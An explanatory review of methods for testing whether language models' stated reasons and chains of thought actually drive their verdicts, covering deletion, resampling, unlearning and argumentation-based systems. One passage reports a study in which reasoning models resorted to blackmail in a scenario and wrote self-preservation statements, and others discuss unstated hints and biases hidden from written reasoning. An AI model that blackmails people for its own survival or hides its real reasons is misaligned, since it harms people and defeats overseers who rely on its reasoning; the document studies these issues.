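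As with the client profiles, a keep-one-in test needs a baseline, which here is 40%. If the baseline had been 90%, the slur step alone would still have produced 91% toxic verdicts and looked sufficient, even though it would have raised the rate by only one percentage point.

### Single removals in current models

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) ran leave-one-out and keep-one-in tests on 16 models, including closed ones. For some of these models, the table shows the percentage of steps that were necessary and sufficient.

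| Model | Film reviews, necessary | Film reviews, sufficient | Maths, necessary | Maths, sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 8.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8 | 91.4 | 4.8 | 88.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1 | 60.7 | 28.4 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8 | 44.3 | 91.3 | 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 88.3 | 1.6 | 87.5 | 1.7 |

Basu and Chakraborty call GPT-5.4's reasoning about film reviews "decorative" and o4-mini's "genuine". I don't think the numbers support either label.

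GPT-5.4 wrote five reasoning steps about the review "very, very slow". Each step was sufficient for the verdict "negative", and none was necessary. Redundant reasons produce this pattern. Mothilal and colleagues want every reason for a toxic verdict to be sufficient, so by their standard such reasons should behave this way. Basu and Chakraborty multiply necessity by one minus sufficiency, which gives the same pattern a score of zero.

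They do consider redundancy. They argue that if a model has k independent routes to an answer, deleting one step disrupts at most 1/k of them, so necessity can be at most 1/k. They conclude that GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd for a film review. But if necessity is at most 1/k, then 0.1% means that k is *at most* 1,000, so k could be 2. In the invented example, two routes were enough to make each step look almost useless.

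The o4-mini figures have a different problem. Given a single step, o4-mini matched its original label on film reviews 1.6% of the time, although there are only two labels and guessing would match about half the time. It's hard to believe that a capable model kept choosing the opposite label, so it probably often failed to give a usable one. Kimi-K2.5 may have had the same problem, since it got 0% of the reviews right when told to answer directly. Basu and Chakraborty take this to mean that it can't do the task without reasoning, but guessing would still get about half right. Someone needs to read the raw answers before relying on these figures.

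Their most useful experiment compares reviews with one clear cue to reviews with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. Conflicting cues raised the share of necessary steps from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 3% to 35% for Claude Opus and from 18% to 30% for GPT-OSS-120B. This fits the idea that a single step matters more when the evidence is closely balanced.

### Pruning the reasoning

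You can remove steps until only those needed for the answer remain, instead of scoring each one. González and Nori (2024) used the causal ideas behind one version of this. They asked models whether numbers were divisible by 6, then asked them to suppose each number was divisible by 3 and answer again. GPT-4's answers gave a probability of sufficiency of 0.505 and a probability of necessity of 0.984, close to the true values of 0.5 and 1. In a similar test, GPT-3.5 was nearly perfect on the direct questions but wrong more than a quarter of the time on the suppositions. These tests show whether a model knows how the conditions combine, but not which conditions it used to answer the direct question.

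Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, applied the same probabilities to individual steps:

1. Check that the full chain leads to the correct answer.
2. Replace one step with an alternative and have a model rewrite everything after it, several times.
3. Have another model judge whether each new chain is sound.
4. Keep the original step only if enough of the new chains fail.

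With Qwen-2.5-72B on primary-school maths, this shortened the chains from an average of 8.1 steps to 2.0, while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. On a hard maths competition, the chains shrank only from 12.5 steps to 12.3. The procedure uses the correct answer as a check, so the gain in accuracy may not carry over to ordinary use. It also tests steps one at a time. If two steps can replace each other, it may drop one and keep the other, or drop both.

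Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, 2026) looked for small sets of steps that were jointly sufficient. They first removed steps that gave away the answer and cut everything after the point where the model had enough to answer. Then they deleted steps one by one, keeping each deletion only if the model still got the right answer in at least four of five tries and the remaining text was reasonably natural for the model. Across five reasoning models and two sets of maths problems, their best method kept 18 to 31% of the steps.

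They also tried other deletion orders. A random order kept 22 to 33%, so their method, which used the model's internal signals, was only slightly better. An order Gemini 2.5 Pro chose from reading the text kept 31 to 43%, which was worse than random in every comparison. When asked whether individual steps were removable, Gemini was right at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so even a strong reader apparently can't tell from the text alone which steps matter.

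### When the model puts the step back

If you delete "the third word is a slur" from the model's reasoning and let the model continue, it may mention the slur again two sentences later. Making it answer immediately prevents this, but can also hide the importance of a step that later reasoning would have built on.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used resampling to measure how much each sentence in a model's reasoning affected its final answer. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations from just before it and compared their final answers with those of continuations that kept the sentence. They counted only continuations whose replacement sentence had a different meaning, because otherwise the model had only reworded the same step. The score was the KL divergence between the two distributions of answers, which measures how much they differ.

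The researchers tested 20 reasoning chains from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on 10 maths problems. The chains averaged 144 sentences, so resampling every sentence in one takes over 14,000 continuations. When the researchers forced the model to answer immediately, calculations seemed to matter most. When they used resampling, sentences that made a plan or went back to check something mattered most.

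In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Its early reasoning pointed to 20, because the number has five digits and each stands for four binary digits. But the first 6 is 110 in binary, without a leading zero, so the answer is 19. Sentence 13 introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal, and the model's chance of reaching the right answer jumped. Forcing the model to answer right after that sentence doesn't show the jump, because it hasn't done the conversion yet.

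Resampling therefore credits a step with everything it leads to. A sentence like "Let me check the third word" could score highly for a toxic verdict without being a reason for it. Bogdan and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't solved the problem of answers with several independent causes, each sufficient on its own.

After one sentence is replaced, the model can still express the original idea later in its reasoning. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared. They call the number of interventions this takes the sentence's *resilience*, and they measure the sentence's effect using only chains in which the idea never returns.

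One study tested four reasoning models in a scenario where they sometimes resorted to blackmail. The models often wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." Eliminating these sentences took only about one to four interventions and barely changed how often the models chose blackmail (KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had a larger effect. An overseer who read the reasoning would probably have attributed the blackmail to self-preservation.

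Keeping only the chains where an idea never returns can bias the result, because those chains may differ in other ways. In a chain that never mentions the slur again, the model may already have classified the comment as harmless. The change in verdict would then partly reflect which chains you kept. The blackmail result also doesn't rule out self-preservation as a motive. It shows that *writing* the sentence made little difference, but the motive could have influenced the model without appearing in the text.

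### When the edited text isn't the model's own

Deleting a sentence or writing one by hand leaves the model with reasoning it might never have produced. If the model detects the edit, its answer may reflect how it handles tampering more than how it reasons.

*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested four large open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The models detected edits to their reasoning no better than chance without a warning, and usually only modestly better with one. Most couldn't reliably tell even when the second half of their reasoning was missing. When told that one step was missing and asked where, they were right only a few percent of the time on a general knowledge test. They were much better at finding an inserted sentence unrelated to the question, which they did 43 to 90% of the time. They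 were about as good at spotting edits to another model's reasoning as to their own.

That is reassuring for deletion tests, but a model can respond to odd text that it can't report. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the next part of the reasoning 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for sentences with a similar meaning that the model had produced itself at that point. The model's own sentences also changed its final decisions much more. Tests with handwritten edits may therefore underestimate how much a model uses its reasoning.

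Resampling largely avoids this problem because the model writes all the new text. You still have to choose which samples to keep, and you may need a great many samples if the model almost never writes the alternative you want.

### When the decision has already been made

A step can also be a report of a decision the model has already made. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for when the model decides by cutting off its reasoning after each sentence and forcing an answer. In gpt-oss-20b, confidence in the answer usually jumped at a single sentence, and the jump was a median of 4.6 times as large as at any other sentence. Depending on the task, the jump came 43 to 68% of the way through the reasoning for gpt-oss-20b, and only 13 to 23% of the way through for Google's Gemma 4. The models often kept checking and doubting their answers afterward,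 but this had little effect on their final answers.

These figures don't show how often a model decides before it starts writing, because Scalena and colleagues excluded problems that the model could already solve without reasoning. Early decisions are most likely on those problems.

They also changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning about competition maths. When they changed half the numbers before the jump and removed everything after it, the answer stayed the same 27% of the time. When they kept the earlier part intact and changed half the numbers after the jump, the answer stayed the same 72% of the time. The earlier part matters more, but edits to the later text, which supposedly no longer mattered, still changed 28% of answers. Garcia's results suggest that the later text often restates the answer, so some of the changed numbers may have been the answer itself.

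Resampling can detect when a decision is already fixed, because every continuation reaches the same verdict. Bogdan and colleagues stopped their analysis when more than 98% of continuations agreed. After that point, a low score correctly indicates that the written step made no difference, but the same consideration may have influenced the decision earlier without being written down.

An unstated influence can also spread across many steps. Macar and colleagues told a model that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, and chose 40 chains of thought in which it gave that answer without mentioning the professor. They pasted longer and longer parts of each chain into a prompt that lacked the hint. The more of the chain they included, the more often the model gave the professor's answer, usually without a sudden jump at any one sentence. Deleting a single step from such a chain would probably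 reveal very little of the influence.

### Making the model forget a step

In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) change the model instead of the text. They train it to make one reasoning step less likely, updating only a part of the network thought to store facts. Then they have the model answer the question again without any reasoning. If the answer changes, they count the step as faithful.

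Unlearning meets all three objections in a different way from resampling. If the unlearning has worked, the model can't restore the step from memory. It doesn't read an edited chain, so it encounters no unnatural text. And even if the model made its decision before writing anything, the test can still detect whether it used the knowledge in the step.

The drawback is that the test no longer measures the effect of writing the step. A sentence could pass even if writing it had no effect on the answer, because the model used the same fact internally. The method also excludes questions where the model gives a different answer with reasoning than without it.

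Tutek and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Unlearning at least one step changed the answer for 22 to 71% of the reasoning chains, depending on the model and dataset. Adding a mistake to the written reasoning changed the answer for 16 to 65%. Unlearning identified more chains as faithful than adding a mistake did in 12 of the 16 comparisons.

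Some of those changes could be side effects. For Llama-3-8B on a set of yes/no questions, unlearning a step also changed 4.3% of the answers to other questions. The chains had about five steps each, so if side effects were independent, about 20% of chains would have at least one changed answer by accident (1 − 0.957⁵), compared with the 31% measured. On school science questions, the same calculation gives 8%, compared with 40% measured, which is much stronger evidence that side effects don't explain all the changes. These baselines are rough because side effects aren't independent.

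An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. Tutek and colleagues list three possibilities: the unlearning missed the relevant knowledge, the model could reach the answer by another valid route, or the explanation was unfaithful. The second is the redundancy problem again, which unlearning steps one at a time doesn't solve.

They also asked people to rate how well individual steps supported the model's answer. The ratings correlated at only 0.15 with how much unlearning each step lowered the answer's probability, so plausibility was a poor guide here too.

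Unlearning would be awkward to apply to the toxicity example. You could try to make the model forget that the third word is a slur, but that would affect its verdict on every comment containing the word. "The speaker threatens to break her legs" is harder still to remove, because the model gets that fact from the comment, not from its training, and could still read it there after unlearning.

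## Systems that compute the verdict from the reasons

The tests so far are used to infer which reasons a verdict depended on after the model has given it. Some systems avoid this inference by having a language model write and score arguments for and against a claim, then using a fixed rule to compute the verdict from the scores. Deleting an argument and recomputing the verdict is then an exact test of whether the verdict depends on that argument, because the rule always gives the same output for the same scores and the model cannot reintroduce the argument.

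### How Argumentative LLMs reach a verdict

Several of these systems build on a method called Argumentative LLMs. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, designed it to judge whether a claim is true or false. It has three steps:

1. The model writes one short argument that supports the claim and one that attacks it, or returns "N/A" if it can't find a convincing one. In a deeper version, it then writes an argument for and against each of those two.
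2. The model rates each argument from 0 to 100%, according to how accurate it is and how compelling a case it makes. These ratings become the base scores.
3. DF-QuAD combines the scores. The claim counts as true if its final strength is above 0.5.

The claim also needs a base score, which acts as a prior. Freedman and colleagues tried both a neutral 0.5 for every claim and the model's confidence that the claim is true.

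Their opening example is the claim "Kepler's works were once banned in Spain." Mixtral, an open-weight model made by Mistral, output "false" when prompted directly. When used as an Argumentative LLM, it generated a supporting argument that Kepler's works were once controversial, with a score of 0.85. Its attacking argument, which scored 0.70, began with a statement that the model had no access to precise historical records. The verdict was "true", with a strength of 0.75.

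Those two scores can't produce 0.75 from a neutral prior. DF-QuAD would give 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.70) = 0.575. To end at 0.75, the claim's prior must have been about 0.71, which the example doesn't show. The table gives the claim's strength under each prior as you remove arguments.

| Arguments kept | Prior of 0.5 | Prior of 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.58, true | 0.75, true |
| Supporting only | 0.93, true | 0.96, true |
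| Attacking only | 0.15, false | 0.21, false |
| Neither | 0.50, false | 0.71, true |

The supporting argument is necessary and sufficient in both columns. But in the last row, a prior of 0.71 makes the claim true before anyone has argued for it, so the prior is a reason for the verdict that isn't among the arguments.

A user who disagrees with an argument's score can change it. In one case, Mixtral wrongly called a claim false because it had given the attacking argument, which contained a fallacy, a score of 0.9. Lowering that score to 0.5 changed the verdict to "true". Freedman and colleagues prove that, under DF-QuAD, such changes never move the claim's final strength in the unintended direction. Raising the score of an argument on the claim's side, or adding a new one, can't lower the claim's strength. Because of this guarantee, one can also safely search for a minimal sufficient set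 by deleting supporting arguments one at a time.

### Accuracy against chain-of-thought prompting

Freedman and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. They adapted the claims from questions about common misconceptions, strategic reasoning questions and medical exams. They also tested an eighth model, GPT-4o, on the medical claims. The table shows the average accuracy across models, with one supporting and one attacking argument per claim.

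| Method | Misconceptions | Strategic reasoning | Medical | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 72.4% | 66.4% | 63.5% | 67.3% |
| Chain of thought | 74.3% | 67.7% | 65.1% | 68.9% |
| Model's confidence alone | 72.4% | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.4% |
| Arguments with a neutral prior | 66.6% | 59.6% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| Arguments with the model's confidence as prior | 73.6% | 66.1% | 61.3% | 66.7% |

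Freedman and colleagues describe their method as performing comparably with chain-of-thought prompting. That is fair for the version that uses the model's confidence, which is about two points behind. But the version with a neutral prior is eight points behind, and 11 points behind (74% against 85%) with GPT-4o, the strongest model they tried.

Most of the better version's accuracy comes from its prior, the model's confidence, which alone gives the right verdict 66.4% of the time. Adding the arguments raises this only to 66.7%. The arguments may have changed many verdicts, but they corrected only slightly more than they made wrong.

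DF-QuAD makes a confident prior hard to overturn. If a claim starts at 0.8, the attack has to outweigh the support by at least 0.375 to bring it down to 0.5. Gaps that large will be rare if a model rates most arguments alike, as Qwen2.5 7B did when it gave every argument in the carbon tax debate 0.8 or 0.9. The two arguments will then usually not change the verdict that the prior alone would give.

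### What the prior contributes in debates

Han and colleagues compared such methods in November 2026, using a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 2,186 yes-or-no questions from six datasets of debates and discussions. The model read each discussion and judged, for example, which side had won a public debate or whether a reply had changed someone's mind.

In Qnt-Arg, the model writes an argument from each speaker's point of view, then rates the validity of each argument separately from the strength of its link to the claim. The prior comes from another model, Perplexity Decider, which returns a probability for each possible answer instead of text.

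| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Argumentative LLMs, one level of arguments | 65.69% |
| Argumentative LLMs, two levels | 64.64% |
| DeepSeek answering directly | 74.38% |
| Perplexity Decider answering directly | 76.99% |
| Qnt-Arg, two levels | 78.41% |
| Qnt-Arg with a neutral prior of 0.5 | 74.75% |
| Qnt-Arg with a neutral prior and a single rating per argument | 72.37% |

The 13-point gap between Qnt-Arg and Argumentative LLMs is misleading because Han and colleagues ran Argumentative LLMs with a neutral prior. In the last row, which is a fairer comparison, Qnt-Arg without the prior and the separate ratings leads the two-level version by about eight points, probably because its arguments come from the people who took part.

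With a neutral prior, Qnt-Arg does little better than DeepSeek answering directly. With Perplexity Decider's prior, it gets 31 more questions right than Perplexity Decider does alone. The arguments help mainly when the prior is uncertain. Where Perplexity Decider is at least 80% confident, adding the arguments corrects 25 errors and introduces 33.

The fixed rule does seem to improve accuracy, though. Han and colleagues also gave a language model the same arguments, links, ratings and prior and asked it for a verdict without the rule. The model was right 75.07% of the time, over three percentage points less than DF-QuAD.

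The prior also affects whether a reason counts as necessary, as one of Han and colleagues' examples shows. In a debate about allowing performance-enhancing drugs in sport, the system had to judge whether the side in favour had won over more of the audience. It had, but Perplexity Decider gave this a prior probability of only 0.385. The arguments raised the value to 0.5261, which made the verdict correct. Removing two rebuttals lowered it to 0.4918 and made the verdict wrong, so the pair counted as necessary.

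If the claim had started at 0.5 instead, the same arguments would have raised it to 0.61 with the rebuttals and 0.59 without them. The verdict would have been correct either way, so the rebuttals would not have been necessary. A user who sees the arguments but not the prior can't tell whether the rebuttals were necessary.

### Removing arguments to find the decisive ones

*ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds the removal test into the system. Several copies of a language model act as experts, and each proposes an answer. The experts then add supporting and attacking arguments, up to three levels deep, and another copy scores them. Each proposed answer has its own graph of arguments, and the system selects the answer with the highest final strength.

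To test an argument, ARGORA cuts its link to the argument above it, which also cuts off everything below it. It then recomputes the answer's strength:

effect of an argument = strength of the answer with the link − strength without it

The effect is positive if the argument helped the answer and negative if it hurt. ARGORA reports the most influential argument overall, the most influential one directly below the answer, and the chain of arguments with the most influential endpoint.

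Jin and colleagues present this as a way to find which chains of reasoning were necessary. But the argument with the largest effect isn't always necessary, because the same answer may still win without it. To test necessity, you have to compare the answer's strength after removing the argument with the strength of its strongest rival. For the comment with a slur and a threat, "toxic" scored 0.83 with both reasons and 0.75 with either one alone. If "non-toxic" has its own graph and scores 0.60, "toxic" still wins with one reason, so neither is necessary. If "non-toxic" scores 0.80, both reasons are necessary, even though each one's effect is still 0.08.

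ARGORA does handle one kind of redundancy. Several experts often make the same point in different words, which inflates the score and hides the effect of removing any one version, so the system discards a new argument if its text is too similar to an existing one. This wouldn't help with the slur and the threat, which are different points that happen to be redundant. Detecting that kind of redundancy requires cutting several links at once, which Jin and colleagues leave for later work.

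With three copies of GPT-4o mini as its experts, ARGORA beat every baseline, including majority votes among three separate answers, on four of seven benchmarks. It tied with the best baseline on one and was less than a percentage point behind it on the other two.

ARGORA can also override the answer its graph produces. A language model acting as judge reads a summary of the discussion without seeing the scores, and rates each answer. If the judge's top-rated answer differs from the graph's and the judge is confident enough, ARGORA looks for a single link whose removal would make the judge's answer win. If removing that link brings the graph close enough to the judge's ratings without changing it too much, ARGORA adopts the judge's answer.

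After such a change, the edited graph produces the final verdict. But ARGORA cut that link because the judge disagreed, and the cut doesn't show whether the argument was bad. The system records each override in its report, so a reader can see that one happened. In the main tests, overrides changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

### Repairing an explanation

Evidence against a reason may also emerge after the model has given its explanation. *ARGUS* (Xiao and Li, 2026) turns the explanation into a Dung-style argumentation graph and checks whether the verdict is accepted under grounded and preferred semantics. If new evidence has undermined the verdict, ARGUS finds a minimal set of edits that restores its desired status.

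The difficulty of this problem depends on the rule for accepting arguments. Under grounded semantics, the time needed grows manageably with the size of the graph. Under preferred semantics, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large graph. For larger graphs, Xiao and Li offer an approximation that uses only the neighbourhood of an argument.

ARGUS was tested on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles, and FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia. It scored 10.3% higher on faithfulness and 14.5% higher on contestability than the best earlier argumentation method. These are relative gains, so a 10.3% improvement would raise a score of 0.60 to about 0.66.

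A repair can make an explanation consistent without making it a better account of how the model reached its verdict. For example, the earlier non-toxic verdict failed once a user pointed out a slur. If every edit carries the same penalty, the smallest repair that restores "non-toxic" is to delete the user's attack. The verdict would then be accepted again only because the slur no longer counts against it. To prevent this, edits that discount new evidence must carry a higher penalty, or the user must ask for the verdict to be rejected instead.

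### Training the model to fit the rule

Argumentative LLMs use a model's scores as they are. Two years later, much of the same team tried training the model to produce better scores (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026, *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*). They fixed the prior at 0.5, allowed any number of arguments on each side, and added a third verdict, "uncertain". The system judges a claim true if its final strength is at least 2/3, false if it is at most 1/3, and uncertain otherwise.

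Training works backwards from the verdict, using labels for whether each claim is true but none for the quality of individual arguments. Suppose a true claim has two supporting arguments, each with a score of 0.6, and one attacking argument with a score of 0.7. The combined support is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, so the claim's final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.84 − 0.70) = 0.57. It should have been 1, so training nudges the supporters' scores up and the attacker's score down.

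The argument writer is trained by reinforcement learning. A set of arguments earns a reward of 100 points if it leads to the right verdict. Otherwise, the reward decreases as the set's total gets further from the right range, to a minimum of −100.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on two sets of claims. The AVeriTeC figures weight the three verdicts equally, so guessing would score about 33%.

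| System | Mixed claims | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 63.5% | 45.4% |
| Direct answer, trained on labelled claims | 65.9% | 44.6% |
| Direct answer, trained by reinforcement | 59.2% | 48.5% |
| Arguments, every score fixed at 0.5 | 55.5% | 40.5% |
| Arguments, untrained scorer | 58.5% | 40.6% |
| Arguments, trained scorer | 67.7% | 46.0% |
| Trained arguments and trained scorer | 66.8% | 45.8% |

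Computing the verdict from arguments lowered accuracy, but training the scorer recovered most of the loss. The trained scorer gave the best result on the mixed claims, though its lead over the trained direct answer is well within the margin of error. Training the argument writer as well didn't help.

Training the scorer led to better verdicts but made its scores less useful as explanations. The researchers had GPT-5 write sets of four arguments in order of quality, and kept only the sets where Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on the order. The trained scorer's ranking matched this order less closely than the untrained scorer's did (a correlation of 0.709, compared with 0.878), so its scores were a worse guide to which arguments were good, at least by those two models' standards.

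Adding the correct order to the training raised the correlation to 0.921. Accuracy on the mixed claims fell to 58.4%, about the same as with no training, but accuracy on AVeriTeC rose slightly to 46.6%. Users can rely on either scorer to identify which argument mattered most to the verdict, but they may have to accept more wrong verdicts if they also want the weights to make sense.

In the row with every score fixed at 0.5, the verdict depends only on how many arguments the model wrote for each side. The system judges a claim true if it has arguments only in its favour, or three for and one against. It judges a claim uncertain whenever each side has two or more arguments. Counting arguments in this way was right 55.5% of the time, only three percentage points less than using the model's scores.

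True claims may have more good arguments in their favour, or the model may already be biased toward one side and write more arguments for it. In the second case, the bias affects the verdict even with a neutral prior, and nothing in the graph explains the bias.

### Changing the reasons for every case

A user's correction to an Argumentative LLM applies to one claim, and the model may make the same mistake on the next. Dejl, Williams and Toni, in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026), address this with a system called ArgEval. It reads policy documents, lists the possible decisions and builds a general graph for each one. Every argument has a condition, such as "the patient is 65 or older". For a new case, a model extracts the relevant facts, and the system drops any argument whose condition isn't met before computing the verdict.

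The researchers tried ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, using four clinical guidelines. One case was an 85-year-old man with a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. ArgEval gave surgery a score of 0.51 because it hadn't accounted for the fact that surgeons can't safely remove a tumour there. The researchers added this to the descriptions of two of the facts that the model extracts. Both arguments for surgery then no longer applied, since they depended on removal being safe. The two arguments against it, with scores of 0.88 and 0.70, lowered surgery's score to 0.02.

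ArgEval also gave 0.51 to a long course of radiotherapy that was unsuitable for this patient. Four arguments supported it, with scores of 0.93, 0.92, 0.88 and 0.87, and two attacked it, with scores of 0.85 and 0.80. With so few arguments, you can test every set:

| Supporting arguments removed | Final strength |
|---|---|
| None | 0.51 |
| Any one | 0.51 |
| Any two | 0.51 |
| Any three | 0.45 to 0.48 |
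| All four | 0.02 |

No supporting argument is necessary, and none is sufficient alone against the two attackers. Any two supporting arguments are jointly sufficient, so there are six minimal sufficient sets. Removing the arguments one at a time or in pairs would have missed this. Overturning the recommendation without removing any arguments required lowering all four supporters to 0.75 and raising the attackers to 0.97 and 0.90, which brought the strength only just below 0.5.

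Together, the corrections for this one patient raised the share of scores that matched the correct recommendation from 80.1% to 87.8% across 360 patients and nine treatments, which is about 250 more matches. The gain is real, but the cases were very alike. With only three tumour locations, a third of the patients had a tumour in the thalamus, so a mistaken correction would affect scores just as widely.

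In ArgEval, using the model's own confidence as the prior lowered the match rate in all eight comparisons, in one case from 69.1% to 44.3%. The same approach had helped in Argumentative LLMs. The results probably differ because ArgEval sets the prior before receiving any information about the patient, so the model is rating the treatment in general.

### What "faithful by construction" covers

The 2026 paper on training describes its verdicts as "faithful, by construction, to the arguments and scores determining the verdict". This narrow claim is true, because anyone with the arguments, links, scores and prior can compute the verdict with a calculator. The model can't give one set of reasons and base its verdict on another, as it could in the Indiana Jones example.

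The guarantee covers the step from the scores to the verdict, but the model's judgement enters before that. An argument-based system could favour women for a nursing job without saying so, as GPT-3.5 did. It might write "this candidate has relevant experience" for both a man and a woman, but score it 0.8 for the woman and 0.6 for the man. DF-QuAD would then correctly compute that the woman should get the job. The explanation would be faithful to the scores, but gender would not appear in it.

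A prior taken from the model's direct answer has the same problem in a more concentrated form, because it combines everything that led the model to that answer into one number without giving reasons. Deleting every argument in the graph would not reveal why the claim started at 0.71. Showing users the prior would at least let them see how much of the verdict comes from it.

ArgEval partly closes the gap, because the model writes and scores the general arguments before it receives a patient's case, so it can't invent them to justify a decision it has already made about that patient. The model could still misread the case description or build a bias into the general arguments, but people can inspect those arguments once instead of for every patient.

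The guarantee no longer holds if a language model gives the final answer. Han and colleagues' second method, which checks facts against web pages, works out which pieces of evidence are accepted under grounded semantics and passes this information to a model. The model then writes the answer and can ignore the information. In 73 to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset, the graph accepted all the evidence, so it didn't help the model choose between sources.

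To find out what influenced the scores, you need the same experiments on the input as for any other model. You could swap the two candidates' genders and run the system again. The graph makes the result easier to interpret because it shows whether the arguments, the scores or the prior changed. You could also keep the original arguments, change only the names and pronouns in them, and have the model score them again. If the scores changed, you would know the scoring was biased. Dejl, Williams and Toni included the patient's sex in every case description even though it shouldn't affect the treatment, but they don't report whether it changed any recommendations.

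## What a failed test says about faithfulness

Suppose a model gives a slur as its reason for calling a comment toxic, but the verdict stays the same when you delete the slur. The slur may have had no influence on the verdict. But a threat elsewhere in the comment may have been enough by itself, or the model may call nearly everything toxic. You can't conclude that the stated reason is unfaithful without ruling out explanations like the last two.

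| What happens | Explanations other than an unfaithful reason | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| The model upholds its full list but not single reasons | The reasons add up; the model judges a list by its length; the question invites it to add more | Show pairs of reasons; pad one reason with irrelevant ones; reword the question |
| Removing a reason changes nothing | Another reason is enough; the model restores the missing one; no edit of this kind affects the verdict | Remove pairs; keep only one reason; check that removing everything changes the verdict |
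| An uncited factor matters more than a cited one | The prompt limited the list; the highest of many noisy scores is high by luck; the edit added a new reason | Ask for a full ranking; retest the top factor on fresh runs; try several replacement values |
| The same reason goes with opposite verdicts | The reason leaves out a direction or an amount; it matters only in combination; the model was defending a verdict it hadn't chosen | Ask for the missing detail and vary it in the input; compare only verdicts the model chose |
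| The model gives the same answer to every probe | It has a habit of saying yes or no; it misunderstands the question; the edits are too small to affect it | Reverse the question; insert an irrelevant reason; include probes with an obvious answer |

### Running the controls

Llama-70B accepted its full lists of reasons as enough for a toxic verdict, but rarely a single reason. To find out why, you could show it the slur with two irrelevant facts, such as "the comment is in English" and "the comment is nine words long". If it accepts all three together as enough, it is judging the list by its length. If it rejects them but accepts the slur and the threat together, it is adding up the reasons. When a model keeps supplying extra reasons, Mothilal and colleagues mention "over-supportive design" as one possible cause. Asking only for a yes or no would avoid inviting those extra reasons.

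All the tests need repeated runs. If a model calls the same comment toxic 90% of the time, two runs on identical text will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A researcher who ran each original and edited comment only once would therefore see about 18% of verdicts change even if the edits did nothing. When Parcalabescu and Frank ran a set of published tests three times on seven models, the results varied a lot because the models wrote different explanations each time.

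Noise is most misleading when you compare a cited factor with the highest-scoring of many uncited ones. Suppose 15 uncited factors each change the verdict 30% of the time, and you test each one three times. Any given factor has only a 2.7% chance of changing the verdict all three times, but the chance that at least one of the 15 does so is about 34% (1 − 0.973¹⁵, if the trials are independent). That factor would look fully necessary, but on fresh runs it would change the verdict only about 30% of the time.

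A reason that goes with opposite verdicts may be incomplete rather than false. GPT-4 cited the amount of positive language both for judging a hotel review genuine and for judging it fake. Moderate praise might well suggest a real guest, while constant praise might suggest a paid reviewer. You could ask the model how much praise is too much, then add praise to the review and see whether the verdict changes near that point.

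Ministral-8B answered that more reasons were needed almost regardless of the input. A useful control would be a comment containing only a death threat, paired with the reason "this is a death threat". A model that still answers that more reasons are needed either gives that answer by default or cannot interpret the question.

### Parcalabescu and Frank's argument

Even with all these controls, Parcalabescu and Frank would not call the result a measurement of faithfulness. Researchers change the input or the written reasoning and check whether the model's outputs are consistent, but they don't examine the process that led to the answer. A model could produce its answers in one way and its explanations in another and still keep the two consistent. It might even do so to deceive. Self-consistency is therefore "a necessary, but not sufficient test for faithfulness".

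The claim that self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness is less secure. Parcalabescu and Frank say that a model could use the same parameters to produce an answer and an explanation that contradict each other. If such an explanation could count as faithful, self-consistency wouldn't be necessary. They leave open how much the processes that produce the answer and the explanation may differ before the explanation stops being faithful.

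To support their case, they ran the existing tests on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The table gives the percentage of explanations that passed on one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

| Test | Answer should | Llama 2-7B | Llama 2-7B chat | Falcon-7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert words into the input | Stay, or the explanation should mention the words | 65 | 52 | 12 | 58 |
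| Suggest an answer | Stay, or the reasoning should mention the suggestion | 1 | 38 | 1 | 100 |
| Cut the reasoning short | Change | 53 | 27 | 1 | 0 |
| Replace the reasoning with dots | Change | 57 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Add a mistake to the reasoning | Change | 58 | 18 | 5 | 0 |
| Paraphrase the reasoning | Stay | 47 | 71 | 99 | 100 |

Llama 2-7B scores as 1% or 65% faithful, depending on the test. GPT-2, a model from 2019, got 37% of the answers right, slightly more than the 33% expected from guessing. On the five tests of written reasoning, its answer apparently never changed, so it got perfect scores where the answer was meant to stay the same and failed every time where it was meant to change. We can't learn anything about its reasons from those perfect scores, because it would have given the same answer anyway.

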